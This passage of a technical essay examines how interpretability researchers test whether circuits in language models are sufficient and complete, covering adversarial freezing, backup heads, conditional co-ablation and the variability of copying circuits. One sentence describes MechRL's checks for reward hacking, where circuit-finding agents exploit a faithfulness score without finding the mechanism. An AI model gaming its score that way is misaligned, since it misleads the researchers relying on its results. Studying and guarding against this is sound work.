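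Using numbers saved from the intact model's run couldn't solve the whole problem. The network with nodes A and B has no normalisation, yet freezing B still creates an ability. The wrong rule for pronouns can also work without any amplification if the search removes signals that oppose it. The saved numbers come from a run on the current prompt, so they may also carry a little information about that prompt.

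### Is rescaling the output a similar problem?

Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to a circuit's final logits. These affect the strength of the circuit's signal much as normalisation does, but unlike normalisation they are the same for every prompt, so they contain no information about which answer is right.

Shifting and scaling the logits can still turn a very weak circuit into a successful one. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 0.3 when the first answer is right and 0.1 when the second is. The first answer always has the higher logit, so accuracy is 50%. Subtracting 0.2 from the difference gives 0.1 and −0.1, and multiplying by 30 gives 3 and −3. Accuracy is now 100% and the loss is 0.05. The shift must change the difference between the two answers' logits, because adding the same number to every logit has no effect.

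The circuit did contain the information, and the rescaling only made it usable. But a difference of 0.2 might not have affected the intact network's answer. If the difference in the intact network varied by 6, the circuit would account for a thirtieth of that variation and still pass the test.

Gao and colleagues found that rescaling can replace a component that the model uses. In the bracket-counting circuit, the last MLP layer converts a signal from an earlier attention head into logits. Ablating this layer raises the loss, but they can remove it if they rescale the earlier signal. They note that this is equivalent to the scale and shift used in pruning. Across the pretraining data, replacing the layer's output with a linear function raised the loss by 0.000058 nats per token, compared with 0.000269 when they set the output to zero.

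The layer therefore does something close to a rescaling, so leaving it out probably does little harm to the explanation here. In other circuits, rescaling could hide real computation, and reporting the fitted numbers would be a simple precaution. A scale of 1.5 suggests a modest correction, while a scale of 30 means nearly all of the circuit's confidence came from the fit.

### Freezing random or adversarial subsets

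The ordinary keep-only test freezes everything outside the kept set at once. If the result depends on two frozen nodes cancelling each other, or on removing one side of a cancellation, the test can't reveal it. We could instead require the circuit to work no matter which of the other nodes are frozen. Write $R$ for the rest of the network and $L(F)$ for the loss with the nodes in $F$ frozen. The requirement becomes

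$$\max_{F \subseteq R} L(F) \le \ell$$

The ordinary test checks only the case $F = R$. The stricter test also checks the intact network, where $F$ is empty. In the example with A and B, the kept set A works when B is frozen but not when B runs, so it fails the stricter test.

The idea comes from *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into simple pieces and learns which pieces matter on each input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require every subset of pieces that includes the important ones to be sufficient. They give the same reason: if two pieces can be removed together but not separately, perhaps because they push the output in opposite directions, both may count as unimportant under the ordinary test, but they count as important under the stricter rule.

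Nobody can check every subset, so two kinds of sample are used. The first turns each unimportant piece down by a random amount. The second adjusts those amounts adversarially, using gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

Testing random subsets can miss a cancellation spread over many nodes. Suppose the kept set outputs $s$, and 100 other nodes each contribute $-s/100$, so the intact network outputs 0. If we freeze each of the 100 with probability one half, the output is usually close to $0.5s$, which still gives the right answer. An adversary choosing which nodes to freeze would leave all 100 running, so the output would be 0 and the ability would disappear.

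But an adversary can also break a correct circuit. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer by 3, and 1,000 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.01 at random on every prompt. Normally this noise adds up to about 0.3. An adversary that can choose a new subset for each prompt will leave only the 500 or so subtracting nodes running. Together they contribute about −5, which outweighs the circuit's 3, so the circuit fails.

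A researcher who has worked on parameter decomposition proposed adversarial freezing in a comment under the critique, and suggested that the adversary should have to choose a single subset for a whole batch. In the example, the noise from each node mostly averages out over a batch of 128 prompts, so the adversary can lower the average margin only from 3 to about 2.65. The researcher also argues that this approach removes the need to freeze the normalisation scale. That makes sense, because a subset that leaves most of the network running also leaves the residual stream at about its normal size.

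The results of Bushnaq and colleagues show how much depends on the strength of the adversary. They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and an average of 205 out of about 10,000 active pieces mattered at each token. With random amounts of ablation, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84. They measured the adversary's damage as the KL divergence from the intact model's output, with the adversary using the same amounts across the batch:

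| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed evenly among its 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The divergence after 160 steps was higher, so the adversary had made the model confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to attacks of about 20 steps and not at all robust to attacks of 160 or more. They add that complete robustness may not be desirable.

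A pass therefore means little unless the researcher states how extensive the adversarial search was. The ablations here also act on pieces of weight matrices rather than on nodes fixed at their means, so the figures don't provide a standard for node circuits. The same logic still applies to node circuits, and it addresses the weakness that A and B illustrate.

### Random sets of the same size

Comparing a circuit with random sets of nodes takes much less computation. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to find circuits, treats high faithfulness as possible evidence of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits the score without finding the mechanism. It therefore checks whether an equally large random part of the network is unfaithful, whether ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether the circuit contains components people had already identified.

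Comparing a circuit with random sets can show that a test is too easy, but it can't show that a searched circuit is genuine. If random sets also score 90%, the score comes from the parts of the network that were never frozen, from the averages, or from the task itself. In the example with 1,000 nodes, the logit difference changes by about 0.5 between male and female names when a random set of 30 nodes is kept, and by 6.8 when the 30 nodes chosen by the search are kept. The gap is this large simply because the search chose the most useful nodes.

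The comparison is more informative when researchers choose the nodes on one task and test them on another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen used prompts of repeated symbols to select eight attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model. They zeroed these heads while the model read 16 short reports and decided which of two states had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

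The search didn't use the reports, so it couldn't have selected heads because they happened to work on those reports. Matching the layers also rules out the possibility that any eight heads at those depths would have the same effect. But this was a knock-out test, so it is evidence that the heads influence the decision, not that they are sufficient for it.

### Tests of a stated hypothesis

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

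- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. They allowed a range of 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after a knock-out of the circuit, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

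The equivalence test would reject A in the example, because A alone outperforms the full network on every question. It might not reject a circuit with the wrong rule for pronouns, because such a circuit can match the model closely on the prompts used in the search. The independence test wouldn't reject A. The full network outputs 0 on every question, so nothing can be related to its score.

Two circuits from compiled programs passed all three tests. None of the four circuits that people had found in trained transformers did. The one for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and the circuit for later years, both in GPT-2 small, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the year circuit with little effect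 on how well either circuit matched the model.

These two circuits still did much better than chance. In a more lenient test, they matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Random circuits of equal size would have been easier to beat. People had also found the two circuits by hand, so an automatic search for a low loss can't explain the result.

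Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a matching prompt and found that knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than knocking out the entire model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. The example with A and B has the same pattern, since freezing A alone gives 0% accuracy and freezing both nodes gives 50%. Shi and colleagues attribute their result to artefacts of the data and don't test whether cancellation contributes. They conclude that a large knock-out effect isn't enough to establish that a circuit is good.

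### Repeating the whole search

A random set of nodes is a weak comparison because nobody searched for it. A fairer comparison runs the same search on a task with no real answer and measures how often it does equally well. Li, Khargonekar and Shen did this for one of their four kinds of prompt, the only one with enough distinct pairs. They shuffled the labels within pairs of prompts and repeated the entire selection procedure 99 times.

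If none of the 99 shuffled runs matches the real one, the p-value is 1/(99 + 1), or 0.01. This is the smallest p-value possible with 99 runs, and it is also the reported value after correction for multiple tests.

The nonsense task in the critique is an informal version of this check, with a single false task that needed about 30 nodes where the real one needed 10. A single comparison can't give a p-value below one half. For the pronoun task, a researcher could divide the ten names into two random groups of five, search for the smallest circuit that gives "he" for one group and "she" for the other, and repeat this for many of the 252 possible assignments. If random groups usually needed 30 nodes and the real genders needed 10, the small circuit would be evidence that the model itself represents gender. If random groups also needed only 10, the circuit's size would not be evidence of this.

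Repeating the search on shuffled answers accounts for the search's flexibility, but it doesn't detect an ability created by freezing nodes. In the example, no node predicts the shuffled answers, so the search would fail on them and succeed on the real ones. A would pass because it carries the right answer, even though the intact network can't use that answer while B is running. Li, Khargonekar and Shen similarly say that their result doesn't establish that the selected heads are the only mechanism.

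## Can a kept set pass the test and still leave out part of the mechanism?

Networks often do the same job in more than one place. A keep-only test can't reveal this, because it checks only whether the kept nodes are enough to do the job, not whether they are all the nodes the network uses for it.

### Two nodes that each suffice

Suppose the right answer $s$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and nodes A and B both compute it, so each has a mean activation of 0. The output node adds their activations and limits the result to the range from −1 to 1.

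| Frozen at the mean | A | B | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $s$ | $s$ | $2s$ | $s$ |
| B | $s$ | 0 | $s$ | $s$ |
| A | 0 | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with an OR gate, each node passes the keep-only test on its own, and freezing just one of them changes nothing.

If the task loss is the same with node A, node B or both, a search for the smallest set will drop one of the two at random. The search penalizes each kept node, so keeping one scores better than keeping both, however small the penalty is. A stricter target loss wouldn't bring the dropped node back, because keeping it doesn't lower the task loss.

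### Completeness is a separate demand

A kept set is *complete* if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour. The usual check is a knock-out test. A alone fails because B still gives the right answer when A is knocked out, while A and B together pass.

But a knock-out can also fail to reveal a missing node. Suppose the output also has to pass through a node G that has no substitute. The set of A and G passes the keep-only test, and freezing it destroys the behaviour because G is frozen, even though the set leaves out B. For the same reason, the large losses that Gao and colleagues saw when they knocked out their weight-sparse circuits don't rule out missing nodes.

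Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition for their indirect-object circuit. It requires the circuit and the full network to respond in the same way when we freeze the same nodes in both. If we freeze A, the full network still works through B, but the circuit of A and G stops working, and this mismatch reveals the missing node. Choosing what to freeze is difficult because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

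Papers score completeness on different scales. Marks et al. and Arora et al. report the share of the logit difference that remains after a knock-out. Gong, Lu et al. (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, follow the stricter definition. They measure how much freezing a chosen set reduces the logit difference in the circuit and in the full network, and report the gap between the two reductions. Bayat Makou, Niu et al. (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report the accuracy that remains. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* takes the accuracy lost, subtracts the loss for a random set of the same size, and divides the result by the full model's accuracy. The last two papers call their measure necessity.

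Here are all four for the first example, without G. The output is the logit difference, and the random set contains only irrelevant nodes.

| Measure | Keeping A | Keeping A and B | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of logit difference remaining | 1 | 0 | Lower |
| Gap in the response to freezing A | 1 | 0 | Lower |
| Accuracy remaining | 100% | 50% (a guess) | Lower |
| Accuracy lost beyond a random set | 0 | 0.5 | Higher |

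A score of 0.5 is therefore perfect on the last scale, for a task with two possible answers, and mediocre on the first.

### Heads that take over

Redundancy needn't be as symmetrical as in the example. A *backup* is a node that contributes little until another node stops working. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output when the main heads for that job stop doing so. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation in language models and called it the Hydra effect. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda later showed that normalisation accounts for part of it, since removing a head rescales the remaining signals.

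Gong and colleagues measured the effect by zeroing the three main heads and adding up each group of heads' direct contribution in favour of the correct name.

| | Intact | Main heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

When the model lost its three largest contributors, its logit difference fell by only 0.28. The backup heads' contribution rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.17, so about half of the compensation came from heads not listed as backups. The combined contribution of those other heads had counted against the right name and now counted in its favor.

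Zeroing the eight backups alone lowers the logit difference by 0.30. Zeroing them together with the main heads lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of zeroing each of the 11 heads alone (0.67). That still leaves a logit difference of 1.27, about half of the original, so the 11 heads would fail a strict knock-out test as an account of how the model favours the right name.

### Removing the main heads first

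To find backups, Gong and colleagues ablate the main heads and look for heads that have become more important. The example with A and B shows why. Suppose a third node, U, also computes $s$, but no other node reads it. Freezing either B or U alone has no effect. Gradients don't distinguish them either, because the sum is $2s$, beyond the limit, so a small change to B leaves the output the same. The difference appears only after we freeze A, when freezing B changes the output from $s$ to 0 and freezing U still does nothing.

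Gong and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no score based on one node at a time in the intact network can always separate a backup from an irrelevant node. Their method, *conditional co-ablation*, has four steps:

1. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
2. Ablate all the main heads together and record the new logits.
3. With the main heads still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure how far the logits move from those new values.
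4. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

If $v_i$ is the change in token $i$'s logit and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives that token, the size of a change is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

averaged over the prompts. This is a weighted variance. It ignores a shift that is equal for all tokens, which wouldn't affect the probabilities, and it gives almost no weight to tokens that the model considers very unlikely. It doesn't use the right answers, so the method needs only prompts and a list of main heads.

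The indirect-object task had three main heads and 141 candidates. The score below is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't on Wang and colleagues' list. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Random (Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head at a time | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

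The conditional ranking is far better with every replacement and depends less on which one is used. The mean, taken over 96 prompts and all token positions, gives the best result in both rows. This may be because zeroing a node also removes the constant part of its activation.

Without the subtraction, ranking heads by the second measurement gives only 0.758 under zero ablation, because heads that were important all along also score highly. The result also depends on which main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that were at similar depths to the real main heads and disturbed the model about as much. Removing these sets instead gave an average of about 0.40, worse than chance.

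Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and about six ranked in the top 20. Dividing the second measurement by the first put all eight in the top 20.

Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by knocking out the main heads, which favours a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contains five heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation found these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for ablating one head at a time.

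One can also find backups without removing anything. Heads whose output size rises and falls with that of the main heads are mostly backups (0.93), and so are heads that attend from the last token to the right name (0.96). Neither result contradicts the proof, because the first ranking compares heads with each other and the second relies on knowing what the backups do. But both show that the intact model contains more evidence about backups than the one-at-a-time scores suggest.

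Two further experiments tested whether the selected heads perform the repair. In the first, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the top eight at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when random heads were held instead. In the second, they added the top eight to a circuit without backups and froze all other heads at their means. The gap between the circuit's response and the full model's fell from 0.47 to 0.24, but was 0.50 when random heads were added instead.

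The second result is weaker than it looks. Ranking heads by the second measurement alone reduced the gap further, to 0.18, although only one of the eight top-ranked heads was a known backup. A circuit can therefore respond by the right amount without containing the right heads.

The evidence from other models is mixed. On a task with repeated sequences of random tokens, Gong and colleagues knocked out ten selected heads along with the main ones in eight models. Removing the selected heads did more damage than removing random heads in all eight, and 6.7 times as much on average. But removing heads chosen by a gradient-based ranking of the intact models did 6.9 times as much, so the clear advantage on the indirect-object task may not be typical.

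### Does one circuit serve every prompt?

A kept set can also be incomplete because the network uses different nodes on different prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a test of this in five models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, logical expressions, indirect objects, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

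For each task, the researchers scored all nodes on each of 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. Necessity is the comparison with a random set described above.

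They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with single MLP neurons, and scored the nodes with both integrated gradients and RelP. In the table, consistency is a median and the other figures are averages.

| | Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
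| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and blocks are consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are specific, but few neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Both findings held under zero ablation and mean ablation. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks and at least 0.80 for neurons.

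The low specificity is partly due to circuit size. In Gemma 2 2B, the integrated-gradients circuit for an addition prompt contains on average 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and almost any task would fail without them. The circuit also leaves too few remaining blocks to form a random set of the same composition, so the necessity figures for that model are hard to interpret.

The indirect-object task was an exception among the neuron circuits, because removing its recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name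 vary from prompt to prompt. A single kept set for the task could therefore omit the part of the mechanism that chooses the answer.

The circuits differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. For heads and blocks, the integrated-gradients and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (nodes in both circuits divided by nodes in either). Integrated-gradients circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. None of these experiments was a keep-only test, so they don't show which circuits would have been sufficient.

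### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only the tokens. Each prompt contains a random sequence of tokens that starts to repeat, as in A B C D … A B C, and the model has to continue with D. They drew the tokens either from one of four bands, grouped by how often tokens occur in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They took three samples from each of these five sets for each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

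The search used Conmy and colleagues' method, which removes connections one at a time. It replaced each connection's value with the value that connection takes on a prompt without the repetition. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Knocking out any of the 75 circuits left an accuracy of at most 0.44%, so each looks both sufficient and necessary.

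The circuits are nevertheless quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. Circuits of equal size would therefore share about 56% and 54% of their connections, respectively. Repeating the search with new words from the same band changes the circuit almost as much as changing the band does. All the circuits can still pass the knock-out test if they share something essential, like G in the example.

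There is good evidence that the circuits express one mechanism. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy on their own band and 86–95% on the others. The connections that all five conditions share include most of the heads known to do this kind of copying. In the largest model, they include all 25 *induction heads*, which find the earlier occurrence of a sequence and attend to the token that came next.

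Bayat Makou and colleagues also started from these shared connections and added the ones they call specific to a band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so the effect was hardly specific to that band. In every model, the rise on the circuit's own band equals the full difference in accuracy between the shared connections and the whole circuit. The additions therefore probably included everything else in the circuit, not just connections found in one band.

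Another test replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This shows that the result of the copying is interchangeable between bands. It is weaker evidence about the steps that produce the result, because the replacement may come after them.

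Some results fit less well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% on common words, but those found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. With mean ablation, the additions in that model raised accuracy by 0.141 on their own band and 0.093 on the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but that isn't evidence that the effects are equal.

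Their tests can detect separate mechanisms when these exist. They trained small transformers on a task in which a cue indicates whether to copy from the prompt or use a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuits found in those six differed in both structure and function. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, as with copying, the circuits differed but worked across bands.

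Most of this variation would disappear in a test that freezes whole nodes. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections shared by all five conditions, the largest model's accuracy was about 12%. It rose to about 97% when they also kept every other connection leaving the same components. A circuit of nodes may therefore look more stable than a circuit of connections because it doesn't specify how the nodes work together.

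### What "the circuit" can mean

Calling a kept set "the" circuit for a task implies that no other set would work, which neither a keep-only test nor a knock-out test checks. The name also leaves out choices that affect the result, such as node size, the scoring method and the prompts. "A circuit of neurons found with RelP on these prompts" is clumsier but more accurate, because it states those choices and doesn't imply that the circuit is the only one.

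Repeating the search helps, though it matters how researchers combine the results. Suppose five searches on the earlier example return A and G three times and B and G twice:

| Nodes that appear in | Combined set | Sufficient? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs | G | No | No |
| At least three runs | A, G | Yes | No |
| Any run | A, B, G | Yes | Yes |

The copying circuits have a similar pattern. In the largest model, the connections present in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, the connections present in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most runs select. This is a sensible way to remove noise from the search, but it also removes any alternative route that the search selects less often. To find those routes, researchers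 would also have to examine the discarded connections, ablating them together with the ones they kept.
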